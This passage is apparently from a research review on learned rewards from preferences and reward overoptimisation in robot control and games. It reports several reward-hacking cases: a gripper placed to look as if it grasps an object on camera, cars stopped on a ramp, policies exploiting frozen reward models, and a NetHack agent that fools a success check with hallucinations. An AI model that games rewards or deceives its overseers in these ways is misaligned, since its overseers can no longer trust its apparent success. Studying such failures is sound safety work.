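The itch-scratching task comes closer to having a narrow target, because a scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The reward model received all the information it needed to check these conditions, but neither more comparisons nor a larger network produced a policy that could scratch. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added an input that directly indicated when a scratch succeeded. The network apparently could not learn this combination of sharp limits from the raw measurements.

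Another of their tests suggests that close comparisons do matter. They simulated a labeller who makes mistakes according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so most mistakes are on close pairs. In the runs where they counted mistakes, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong. Policies trained with this labeller did far worse than those trained with perfect labels, although the reward models' held-out accuracy was just as high. In theory, such mistakes can help by showing how large the differences are, but any such benefit was too small to make up for the damage.

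Reward learning also failed in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft task with four discrete actions. Although the reward model had 94.3% held-out accuracy, the policy trained on it had a true return of −747, compared with 179 for the policy trained on the true reward. In HalfCheetah, a task with a two-legged runner and continuous actions, the reward model was misleading only when it was trained on few comparisons. With more comparisons, the learned reward was roughly right, and Tien and colleagues attribute the policy's remaining poor performance to the training algorithm. They point out that HalfCheetah's true reward depends essentially on forward speed alone. In this small set of tasks, a complicated true reward therefore predicted failure better than continuous actions did.

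Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied how finely a policy could set its actions. They wrote their flawed rewards by hand rather than learning them from preferences. In a traffic simulator, a policy controlled the acceleration of some of the cars, and the researchers rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a chosen step. As they made the step smaller, the flawed reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell.

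This suggests that finer control gives a policy more ways to exploit a bad reward, but the test covered only one environment and one network size. It also varied the precision of the policy's actions rather than the precision the task required. Pan and colleagues' most detailed traffic example is an exploit that requires no precision. The flawed reward was the cars' average speed, and larger networks learned to stop a car on the ramp so that it never slowed the highway by merging. Larger networks also lowered the true reward in a simulated epidemic, where the policy could only tighten, relax or maintain restrictions.

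### What the labeller cannot see

A labeller can only reward what the clip shows. In 2017, OpenAI reported that a robot meant to grasp an object had instead learned to place its gripper between the object and the camera. It looked to the labeller as if the robot was holding the object, so the labeller approved the behaviour.

Such mistakes are likely with a single camera. If the gripper misses by 1 cm in a direction 10 degrees away from the line of sight, the visible gap is only 1.7 mm wide, and if it misses exactly along the line of sight, no gap is visible. More comparisons from the same camera do not help, because the labels contain the same error every time. A second camera at right angles to the first would show almost the whole gap.

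*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes, including a case of AI getting around human oversight of physical manipulation. Anecdotes show that this can happen but not how often. The problem isn't confined to precise tasks, since someone judging a long report may also miss what matters. Precise tasks are more vulnerable insofar as success depends on small gaps, contact or force, which video often doesn't show.

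A reward model trained on correct labels can still learn the wrong reward if it lacks relevant information. In one version of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid the state of the food from both the reward model and the policy. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate was 4.0%, compared with 97.3% when nothing was hidden. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the missing information had made the learned reward worse without preventing the robot from doing the task.

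### Errors that grow while the robot moves

A robot's position errors can grow much faster than the sum of its reward errors, because each position error affects the next action. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies this for policies that learn by copying an expert.

In a simplified version of their argument, a robot's offset from its path grows by 5% at each step without correction. The offset either stays on the same side of the path or switches sides at every step. The expert's demonstrations do not show which, because the expert never leaves the path. If the learner corrects in proportion to the offset, with a factor $k$, each step multiplies the offset by $1.05+k$ in the first case and $-1.05+k$ in the second. For any $k$, at least one of these has a magnitude of 1.05 or more, so in the worse case a starting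 error of 0.1 mm grows to at least 13 mm after 100 steps.

Their main theorem applies even to stable systems, in which every disturbance would die out if the robot did nothing. A smooth policy that copies the expert's actions well in the demonstrated states can still destabilise such a system just outside them. In the worst case, the error in execution is larger than the error on the expert's own states by a factor that grows as $1.05^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps, until it reaches a ceiling. This factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. In a simulation of such a system, the error of ordinary imitation on held-out demonstrations kept falling during training while its error in execution rose.

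With discrete actions, a learner can often match the expert exactly, and the compounding is then at most polynomial in the number of steps. A learner that outputs a joint torque will almost never match it exactly. Of all the arguments here, this one separates continuous from discrete actions most clearly, but it concerns errors in copied actions, and only some of its assumptions carry over to learned rewards:

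- The learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions. This is common in robotics, but does not hold for a planner with an accurate simulator.
- The learner cannot try anything out after seeing the data. This holds when a developer trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings, and the theorem covers such training even if the reward is correct. It does not hold for the loop that Christiano and colleagues used, in which the policy acts, drifts and gets new scores for the result.
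- The policy is smooth, has no memory, and adds at most random noise that is the same in every state. Many standard control policies fit this description.
- The demonstrations cover a narrow set of states. If they are spread widely enough and the expert corrects disturbances, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that simple imitation avoids exponential growth.

The theorem therefore does not imply exponential losses for a policy that practises against a learned reward. Practice can remove the drift if the reward model penalises it. A score as coarse as the one in the peg example would hardly penalise the first few millimetres of drift, so training would do little to correct them.

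### What can absorb small errors

Engineers have long made robots work despite inaccurate models and imperfect parts, which is a reason to doubt that small errors must ruin precise tasks. Suppose a controller halves its remaining offset at every step while making a new error of up to 1 mm. The offset never exceeds 2 mm, and the peg still fits. Without correction, the errors could add up to 200 mm over 200 steps. Simchowitz and colleagues prove more generally that if the policy and the robot together damp disturbances, the loss in performance from imitation errors is at most a constant multiple of their sum.

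But feedback only corrects departures from the target the controller was given. If the reward model places that target 4 mm too far to the right, a better controller will miss the hole more consistently. Feedback also works badly when the policy choosing the corrections is flawed. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, executing eight planned actions without checking the results in between performed better than choosing each action separately, because the system's own stability damped the errors.

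Compliant hardware can compensate for a misplaced target. If a springy wrist and a bevelled hole let the peg slide in from 8 mm away, the policy that aims 4 mm to the right succeeds. The reward model's error is unchanged, but the task now requires less precision. This works only for errors smaller than the new tolerance, and it does not correct an arm that has learned to spin.

Better sensing can make the reward itself more accurate. Tan and colleagues tested reward models and general vision-language models on 180 recordings of real robots stacking blocks, folding a shirt or clearing a desk, split equally between successes, partial successes and failures. Their own reward model classified 83.9% of the recordings correctly with one camera view and 92.8% with several. GPT-5 also scored 83.9%, and they report that such general models often misclassified near misses as successes. Two earlier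 reward models scored below 40%. The researchers blame this mainly on those models' reliance on a single view, but that can't be the main reason, because their own model did well with one view.

They then used the multi-view reward model to train real robots on eight tasks, including inserting a block into a matching hole. Average success reached 95.2% after about 150 attempts, compared with 68.0% for a method that rewarded only completed tasks. A learned reward can thus be good enough for fairly precise work, but this reward model had been trained on labelled progress in about 3,400 hours of video and was given a demonstration of each new task before training began. A person could also intervene during training. The experiment did not test whether a few hundred or a few thousand preference comparisons could produce an equally reliable reward.

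## Measured exploitation in robot control

The planner that Bakshi and Bose studied uses a learned reward to search for actions at every control step. It creates 256 plans by adding random noise to the actions the reference policy would take, then averages them to choose the robot's next action. Each plan's weight in the average is proportional to $e^{\hat J/\lambda}$, where $\hat J$ is the plan's learned return and $\lambda$ is the temperature.

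A lower temperature $\lambda$ means harder search. At $\lambda=3$ (gentle search), a plan that scores 0.05 higher than another gets less than 2% more weight. At $\lambda=0.01$ (hard search), it gets about 150 times as much weight, so the highest-scoring plan largely determines what the robot does.

The planner used the simulator itself to predict where each plan would lead, so bad predictions of the robot's movement couldn't cause a failure. Bakshi and Bose also ran the same planner with the simulator's true reward. If searching harder improves results with the true reward but worsens them with the learned one, the reward model is the cause.

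For two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper, Bakshi and Bose used 2,000 comparisons that crowd workers had made for an earlier project. These agreed with the true ranking on 73% of pairs for HalfCheetah and 64% for Hopper. For a simulated arm, a program supplied most of the labels, and its labels agreed with the true ranking on 86% to 88% of pairs. They also labelled several hundred pairs of arm clips themselves, without seeing the returns.

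The table gives the average true return, with the number of successful runs in brackets for the arm.

| Task and labels | Reference policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 computed labels | 898 (10 of 10) | 707 (18 of 20) | 504 (11 of 20) | 1,090 (10 of 10) |
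| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 (10 of 10) | 851 (20 of 20) | 216 (0 of 20) | 1,090 (10 of 10) |
| Sliding a plate, 500 computed labels | 1,111 (10 of 10) | 950 (20 of 20) | 436 (15 of 20) | 1,139 (10 of 10) |

On HalfCheetah, harder search with the learned reward cut the true return from 480 to 262, while harder search with the true reward raised it from 884 to 980. Averaging all 256 plans equally, which amounts to not searching, earned 233, so harder search with the learned reward lost most of the gain from gentle search.

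The drawer task with human labels had the worst result. The reference policy opened the drawer in all 10 runs, but the planner opened it in none of 20 runs at any temperature of 0.1 or below. Adding the second labeller's comparisons, which brought the total to 500, did not help.

Most of Hopper's decline may have nothing to do with the reward model, so it is weaker evidence of exploitation than it looks. Its return fell from 468 to 356 with the learned reward, but it also fell from 575 to 396 with the true reward. Under harder search the robot usually fell over before the episode ended, because each plan covers only 20 steps and a lean that leads to a fall later does not lower the plan's total reward. The two final returns differ by 40, which is less than the standard error of that difference.

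### Where search did and did not fail

With more comparisons, harder search stopped lowering the return on one arm task but not on another. With 2,000 computed labels, it raised the return on the drawer task from 899 to 948 but lowered it on the plate-sliding task from 977 to 319. Human labels weren't always worse than computed ones. On the same plate-sliding pairs, hard search reached a return of 1,066 with human labels and 499 with computed ones.

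On a third arm task, opening a window, search raised the return for every number of labels tested, from 295 without search to between 375 and 392 under hard search. A button-pressing task and two tasks with a simulated hand gave no clear evidence of exploitation.

The window task tolerates noise better than the others. The random noise in the plans lowered their true return by 0.33 standard deviations on the window task and by 0.7 to 2.2 on the others. Choosing among the noisy plans more than made up for this loss on the window task, but made up for only part of it on the others. Sensitivity to noise is a rough measure of required precision, so this fits the idea that precise tasks are more exposed to exploitation. But the window task is only one exception, and its reference policy may simply have left more room for improvement.

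Bakshi and Bose plotted true return against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the planner's weights and equal weights. Within each task, the results roughly followed $ad-bd^2$, the same form that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-N with language models. True return rose and then fell only for the walking robots, peaking near $d=1$. It fell from the start on the drawer and plate tasks and rose throughout on the window task.

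### Why the drawer stayed shut

The human labels for the drawer agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs where the labeller made a choice, and the reward model's held-out accuracy was 0.97, the highest in the study. The problem was apparently the 55 of 300 pairs where the labeller could not tell the two apart.

Bakshi and Bose trained further reward models on the same 300 pairs. With every pair in its true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and dropping 55 pairs at random gave the same result. When they kept only the pairs the labeller had decided, again in their true order, the drawer never opened. Neither the labeller's few mistakes nor the smaller number of pairs can explain this difference, so the planner must have needed the order of the close pairs, which the labeller had left undecided.

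This is the most direct evidence for the last section's argument that close comparisons limit what a reward model can learn about precise movement. However, the test covered only one task and one labeller, and the drawer stayed shut in 4 of 10 runs even with perfect ordering.

The planner failed in two ways. With computed labels, it lifted the arm into a part of the workspace that did not appear in the training clips and kept it there. The reward model gave these episodes much higher scores as their true return fell, so the planner had found states whose reward the model overestimated.

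With human labels, the arm pulled in front of the handle without touching it, about 10 cm short. The reward model's score for the whole episode fell along with the true return, and the same happened on the plate task. Bakshi and Bose think the planner was choosing plans that only looked good in advance. Suppose that, because of an error, the best plan always has a high predicted reward ten steps ahead. The robot takes the first action, searches again, and finds another plan whose reward is again ten steps away, so it never collects the reward it is moving towards.

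Only the first failure is overoptimisation in the usual sense, where the behaviour itself earns a higher learned score. In the second, searching harder raised the scores of the chosen plans but lowered the score of what the robot actually did. Bakshi and Bose present both explanations as their interpretation and have not proved either.

The plate task also shows how a short planning horizon can add to the loss. The planner favoured plans that were better than average under the true reward over their 20 steps, and the loss came after those steps. The same 20-step planner did well with the true reward, so errors in the learned reward must still have contributed.

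The results do not depend on this planner. Bakshi and Bose also used best-of-N to pick single actions from noisy copies of the reference policy's action, with a reward model trained on 500 pairs. Taking a single noisy action at each step earned 755 on the drawer and 878 on the plate, while picking the best-scoring of 16 earned 530 and 375. With 2,000 training pairs, selection helped at every N. Hard search also lowered true return when the planner predicted movement with a learned model instead of the simulator, and when a reward model scored camera images.

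Bakshi and Bose also found that gentler search, calibrated on the planner's own proposals, avoided most of the losses on the arm. All the experiments were in simulation, and most of the reward models were small two-layer networks. Many results rest on 10 runs (five reward models with two starting positions each). The work is a preprint submitted to the IEEE, and they have not yet released their code. Every task involved continuous movement, so the study can't show whether overoptimisation would do less harm in strategic tasks.

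### A policy that learns to open the wrong drawer

Reward errors can do harm even while a policy gets better at its task. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet with a simulated arm. The drawer above it was already partly open. They counted an attempt as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open, and as a wrong-object failure if the task failed and the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further. They measured these outcomes using the simulator's internal state, which the reward models couldn't access.

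Luo and colleagues tested two published reward models that score videos of robots. The first comes from *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026). Its training data came from more than a million recordings, which the researchers compared automatically, without adding human preference labels. They paired successful attempts with failed ones, forward videos with partly reversed ones, and videos of the requested task with videos of other tasks. They also trained the model to predict progress and success, and Luo and colleagues mainly used the success prediction as the reward.

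The second model, RoboReward-8B, learned from progress scores rather than comparisons. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained it on 45,072 videos scored from 1 to 5. Some scores came from people who had watched a robot attempt a task. For the rest, they gave successful demonstrations the top score and used software to create failures by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. The drawer experiment therefore tests learned rewards in general, not rewards learned from human preferences.

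The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of episodes and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. Each training run used 5,040 episodes, and Luo and colleagues evaluated every trained policy on the same 512 episodes. As a control, they trained the same starting policy using the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened as the reward.

| Reward used in training | Runs | Change in successes (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
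|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-object failures were 9.2 points more common with Robometer than with the control (95% interval about 5 to 13 points). Someone who looked only at the success rate would have thought training had worked.

The cause is that Robometer scored the starting policy's wrong-object failures almost as high as its successes, with averages of 0.61 and 0.64. The average over all attempts was only 0.32, because most attempts got almost nowhere. Under KL-regularised training, the best policy multiplies the starting policy's probability of each attempt by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the attempt's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and every attempt earns the average score for its outcome,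 successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%, while the remaining failures drop from 69% to 47%.

Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, because most failures were easy to recognise. For wrong-object failures, the figure was 54%, a weakness that a test of overall accuracy would not have revealed.

### An error about objects, not movement

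The reward model misjudged which drawer the robot should open rather than how to open it. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to "open the top drawer" and rescored the same videos, Robometer still scored attempts that opened the middle drawer higher (0.75) than those that opened the top one (0.60). With the instruction "pick up the cup", all the scores fell below 0.02. Robometer could apparently recognise the type of task but not the object named in the instruction. RoboReward-8B also scored the middle drawer slightly higher when the instruction named the top one.

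The result also held when Luo and colleagues set the limit for the upper drawer anywhere from 5 to 40 mm, so it does not depend on a difference of a few millimetres. The arm needs physical skill to open any drawer, but the two drawers it chooses between are clearly different options.

The failure also didn't require errors to add up over many steps. An episode contained 75 decisions, but the main experiment gave only one learned score, at the end. Luo and colleagues also tried the training method recommended for Robometer, which rewards estimated progress at every step, applies a penalty for each step and ends the episode when the model predicts success. This again produced 9.2 points more wrong-object failures than true completion. The two methods differ in several ways, so the matching results don't prove that the number of scores has no effect.

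In a more restricted experiment, the policy stayed fixed and training could only choose which of 24 random inputs to feed into it. In one run, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79 while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, which is overoptimisation in the strict sense. Wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Training on true completion instead gave 54 successes. Across the five drawer runs with Robometer, successes fell reliably in three and wrong-object failures rose in all five. An optimiser therefore doesn't need fine control over a robot's actions to exploit a reward, since a choice among 24 inputs was enough here.

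Wrong-object failures rose reliably in only 11 of the restricted experiment's 29 settings, which also included a second task and another reward model.

### Predicting the failure, and testing it on a real robot

The second task was to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy chose between the cubes largely by their position, and Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from one of the two positions. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that training would favour the wrong cube if a similar-looking decoy was in the higher-scoring position. They made predictions for three arrangements before training.

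In the arrangement predicted to cause trouble, training with Robometer raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%, while training on true success eliminated them. In the other two arrangements, training with Robometer also eliminated wrong-object stacks and raised the success rate to 88% and 84%. The same reward model could help or harm depending on where the cubes were. The calculation behind these predictions can serve as a check before training.

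Luo and colleagues then ran the drawer policies on a real robot arm without further training. They carried out 120 trials with the starting policy and 120 for each type of reward, divided among three training runs.

| Policy | Successes (%) | Wrong-object failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0 | 10.0 |

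The two trained groups differ in wrong-object failures by 14.2 points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25. An earlier test with 40 trials per policy found a difference in the same direction but was too small to be conclusive. Luo and colleagues also found that re-rendering each video with the other objects back in their original places removed the effect.

This is better evidence about cause than most studies of robot rewards provide, because the control changes only the reward and the result holds on hardware. But it covers only two tasks, and the starting policies rarely succeeded. If a policy already opened the right drawer most of the time, it would make few low-scoring attempts that training could turn into wrong-object failures.

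### Acrobatic flight learned from comparisons

Preference learning has also worked on a demanding control task. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to fly a small drone in continuous vertical loops. The policy set the drone's total thrust and rotation rates, updating them 50 times a second on the real drone. A labeller compared 1.25-second clips, and training used 1,000 comparisons.

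Their reward model consists of five small networks, each of which predicts a reward for every step. The average of the five is the estimated reward, and their standard deviation measures how uncertain it is. Over a clip, the estimates add up to a total $\mu$, and the squared standard deviations add up to a variance $\sigma^2$. The predicted probability that a labeller prefers clip A to clip B is

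$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This replaces the Bradley–Terry formula. For example, suppose that each clip has 62 steps, the networks' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.05 at each step, and clip A's total is 0.5 higher. The predicted probability is then 0.82. If the networks disagree twice as much, it drops to 0.67.

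The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which is usually too optimistic. The five networks could also make the same mistake, and comparing their outputs would not reveal it.

While training the policy, Merk and colleagues added a random bonus to the reward, making the bonus larger where the networks disagreed more. This encourages the drone to try unfamiliar manoeuvres, including ones that the reward model may overrate. They regularly collected new comparisons and retrained the networks, so the labeller had a chance to correct such errors. Each time, they also reset the network that had done worst on the new comparisons.

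A program first made the comparisons using a hand-made reward, so that performance could be measured. The reward favours speed around a circle and penalises jerky commands and leaving the circle's plane. The table gives the average and standard deviation of this reward over three training runs.

| Training method | Best score during training |
|---|---|
| Hand-made reward used directly | 432 ± 191 |
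| Standard preference learning | 239 ± 158 |
| Preference learning with the new method | 382 ± 81 |

The new method reached 88.4% of the score achieved by using the hand-made reward directly, compared with 55.2% for standard preference learning. Because there were only three runs and the results varied widely, the gap between the two preference methods could be due to chance. On a standard walking benchmark, the new method scored 815, compared with 719 for standard preference learning and 931 for the true reward.

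These figures can't show whether overoptimisation occurred. Each is the best score reached at any point in training, so if the true reward had peaked and then collapsed, the table would show only the peak. Picking the best saved policy in this way helps protect against overoptimisation, but it requires access to the true reward or a person who can judge the results.

Merk and colleagues also trained a policy on 1,000 comparisons made by one person, which took 4 hours and 43 minutes including training. The same person then chose which saved version to fly, and it performed loops on a real 220-gram drone without further training. With the same settings, they also trained a policy to fly a vertical figure of eight using only human comparisons. However, all four policies they tested could fly loops on the real drone, including the one from standard preference learning. The flights therefore show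 that preference learning can work for this task, but not that the new method was needed.

The human labeller's choices agreed with the simulator's hand-made reward on only 60.7% of pairs, excluding ties. The labeller had also designed that reward, so unfamiliarity with the task can't explain the disagreement. Merk and colleagues think people judge smoothness, timing and overall impression, which the reward doesn't fully capture. If so, a policy could lose simulator reward while improving by the labeller's judgement, which matters for any experiment that treats the simulator's reward as the true one.

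It is also unclear how much precision the task requires. Flying loops requires fast, well-coordinated commands, and the drone can't stop halfway to recover. But Merk and colleagues didn't measure how far it could stray from the ideal loop before a labeller would call it a failure. A loop 10 cm too wide may still look good, while an error of that size in reaching for a handle would keep a robot arm from opening a drawer.

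The drone had another advantage over Bakshi and Bose's arm, because its reward model kept receiving comparisons of the policy's latest behaviour. In their main experiments, Bakshi and Bose fixed the reward model before the search began. When they instead collected half of the 500 drawer labels on the planner's own behaviour, hard search opened the drawer in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 11 of 20 before. New comparisons may explain part of the drone's success, but the two studies also differ in the task, the optimiser and the number of labels.

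## Do strategy-heavy tasks tolerate reward errors better?

Suppose a player can take three routes through a dungeon, with true returns of 10, 7 and 2, and a reward model's estimate of each return may be off by up to 1. In the worst case, the estimates are 9 for the best route and 8 for the second-best, so a player who picks the route with the highest estimate still takes the best one. If errors can reach 2, those estimates may be 8 and 9, and the player takes the second-best route and loses 3 points.

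In reinforcement learning, the action gap is the difference in true value between the best option and the next best. If no estimate is off by more than $\epsilon$, the best option can be underestimated by at most $\epsilon$ and any other overestimated by at most $\epsilon$, so errors can change the choice only if the gap is $2\epsilon$ or less. *A Convergence Framework for Deep $V$-Learning* (2026) applies this condition to networks that estimate values.

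The main reason to expect strategy-heavy tasks to tolerate reward errors is that their options can differ widely in value. If the differences are large enough, a moderately wrong reward model still ranks the best option first, so performance doesn't drop.

Options that are very close in value are also fairly safe, because confusing them does little harm. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) notes that a larger gap makes a wrong choice more harmful but less likely. The table shows this trade-off for two options whose estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1.

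| Action gap | Chance of choosing the worse option | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 24% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.001% | 0.00007 |

The average loss is greatest when the gap is about as large as a typical error, as *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) also concludes. A task with small gaps is therefore not necessarily dangerous, but it becomes dangerous if it contains many such choices and their losses add up.

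### Why fine control has small gaps

With continuous actions, some actions are arbitrarily close to the best one, so the gap in value between the best action and the alternatives is zero, and almost any error changes the choice. The resulting loss depends on how quickly the true value falls away from the best action. Suppose a gripper $x$ millimetres to the right of centre has a true value of $1-x^2/100$, and the reward model wrongly adds 0.02 per millimetre to the right. The model's score then peaks 1 mm to the right of centre, where the true value is only 0.01 below its maximum. Doubling the error doubles the distance and quadruples the loss in true value.

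The 3 mm hole in the earlier peg example is different because an aiming error has no effect until it exceeds the tolerance, and then the peg doesn't go in. The tolerance protects the policy as an action gap does, and precise tasks are those with little of this protection.

More frequent decisions also shrink the gaps in value between actions. Suppose one motor command earns 1 more unit of return per second than another. One wrong decision loses 0.1 units if the controller decides 10 times a second, but only 0.02 if it decides 50 times a second. If value estimates can be off by 0.03, the better command always has the higher estimate at 10 decisions a second, but may not at 50. Choosing the worse command for ten seconds loses 10 units at either rate.

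*Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) points out that many simulated control benchmarks divide continuous time into steps in this way, and that the values of all actions become equal as the steps get shorter. The gap between these values shrinks in proportion to the step length, according to *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015), a simple change to the learning rule widened the gap and led to significantly better performance.

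These results concern errors in estimated values, which can differ arbitrarily between two actions. When two motor commands lead to nearly the same states, a reward model scores almost the same future for both, so its errors partly cancel. Small gaps in value between actions therefore don't prove on their own that fine control is more exposed to reward model errors.

### How a long game loses its protection

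Reward errors of up to $\epsilon$ per step can add up to $H\epsilon$ over $H$ steps, so the best dungeon route is guaranteed to stay ranked first only if its lead exceeds $2H\epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ = 0.05 and a lead of 3 points, $H$ must be below 30.

The better route in a long game stays protected from reward errors if its lead grows with the number of steps. For example, a route that earns 0.15 more at every step always has more than the 0.10 per step it needs. The protection is lost when the total lead stays fixed as the number of scored steps grows.

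Even the route worth 2 can then win. If the policy spends 200 steps in a room that the model overrates by 0.05 per step, the route appears to be worth 12. The value-gap argument also assumes a fixed list of options, but a capable policy may find strategies that nobody considered when choosing the reward.

The reward model may also assign similar rewards to two outcomes whose true rewards differ greatly, because comparisons without labelling mistakes show only which outcome is better. Estimating the size of the gap requires other comparisons that link the two outcomes.

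### Atari games and simulated robots

The early results are evidence against the hypothesis that continuous control suffers more. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* covers eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. With 1,400 computed labels, the robot policies did slightly better on average than policies trained on the true reward. With 3,300 computed labels, the game policies matched or approached ordinary reinforcement learning in BeamRider and Pong, but no number of labels was enough for this in Space Invaders or Breakout.

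The robot tasks had rewards that were easier to learn, though. Most were linear functions of distances, positions and velocities, whereas the Atari reward model had to infer the state of the game from the screen. With human labels, the policy never got past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because clips of one or two seconds are hard to judge in that game. In Enduro, a racing game, human labels worked better than the game's score because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car.

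In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues used up to 6,800 comparisons per game on nine games and also trained the policy on recordings of an expert player. Two of their results fit the value-gap argument well. In Enduro, points accumulate with the car's speed, so similar clips often differ by a single point. The reward model failed to order many of these pairs but learned to penalise crashes, and the policy played well. In Q\*bert, a reward model trained on human labels could not distinguish covering one tile from covering two in a short clip, but its total over 1,000 steps still followed the true score closely.

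Other games show the argument's limits. In Seaquest, a submarine has to collect divers and bring them to the surface. Policies trained on learned rewards scored about 500, compared with 12,400 for a policy trained on the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues give two reasons. They had removed the breaks between games, and their small penalty for losing was worth less than the extra time that a submarine could spend shooting if it never surfaced. The comparisons also failed to convey how much more a full rescue is worth than shooting enemies. The strategic gap was large, but the reward model didn't reproduce it. (The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the policy trained on the true reward received feedback at every step.)

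The clearest evidence comes from a test by Ibarz and colleagues, who froze the reward model from a successful run of each game and trained a new policy against it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policy did much worse than one whose reward model had kept receiving new labels. During training, the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed.

This is overoptimisation in the strict sense, and it occurred with only 18 discrete actions to choose from. It also occurred in games that require strategy. The researchers picked these three games because they are hard to explore, and success in them depends heavily on going to the right places in the right order.

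Ibarz and colleagues attribute the failures partly to rewards that are accurate over long periods but badly timed. For example, if a reward model gives reward just before the player picks up an object, a policy can approach the object, collect the reward, back away and repeat. New comparisons corrected such behaviour once it became common, and persistent exploitation occurred only with frozen reward models. With new labels, the score sometimes dipped while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes.

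Human labellers also introduced strategic errors. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they valued hitting the ball above scoring points, so a policy could earn reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

### A language model's preferences in NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game with randomly generated levels, and a single game can last thousands of turns. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained policies to play it without human labels. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, compared 500,000 pairs of situations using only the short messages the game displays, such as "The door opens." The researchers trained a reward model on these preferences and did not update it afterwards.

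A policy trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. The score rewards going deeper, so the policy trained on it descended quickly to levels where monsters soon killed it. The learned reward was higher for fighting, gaining experience and exploring, which kept the player alive longer. Combining both rewards worked best. Crude judgements about the type of event were therefore enough to improve play in a long game, even with a frozen reward model.

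The result depended on dividing the reward for each message by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in that game, so that repeating a message soon brought almost no reward. Without this rule, the policy got stuck in endless loops. It kept trying to pick up equipment because the language model ranked messages about doing so highly, even though the policy had no action for it.

In another task, the policy had to find the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. With the learned reward and the game's own success reward combined, it succeeded in about 30% of attempts, but it almost never left the first level. It had learned to wait for a particular monster, kill it and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations that make other monsters appear in changing shapes. If it then stayed close to a monster without attacking and survived, the monster might eventually look like the Oracle,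 and the game would record a success.

The policy exploited a fault in the game's success check, so this was not overoptimisation of the learned reward. A policy trained on the success check alone never found the trick. Training on the learned reward gave the policy the skill to survive long enough to use it. Dharna and colleagues describe the case as familiar reward hacking by a much more competent agent. When Klissarov and colleagues counted only successes without hallucination, the policy still learned the task but succeeded less often.

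Small changes in the preferences could change the whole strategy. With a reworded prompt that had nearly the same meaning, the policy went down through the dungeon to find the Oracle as intended. The same rewording made no significant difference when the goal was a high score. Klissarov and colleagues explain this by the range of behaviour that counts as success, which is narrow for finding the Oracle and wide for scoring highly. If they are right, a task may be sensitive to reward errors because only a narrow range of behaviour succeeds, even if it doesn't require precise movement.

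### Later work in games

The task that best fits the value-gap argument comes from Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*. They trained a policy to imitate human players of the console game Bleeding Edge. Players leave the starting island by one of three jump pads, and the imitating policy used all three. The researchers wanted it to use a particular one, so they had a program compare recordings by that preference. About 100 comparisons were enough for a reward model to order more than 90% of test pairs correctly. Further training with such reward models led the policy to use the chosen pad consistently.

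The policy could already walk to each pad, so the reward model only had to distinguish three very different outcomes. The reward model also gave one score per attempt, so its errors could not add up over the hundred or so actions. The study is good evidence that an easy strategic choice needs few labels, but it used only computed labels and did not compare the task with one that requires precision.

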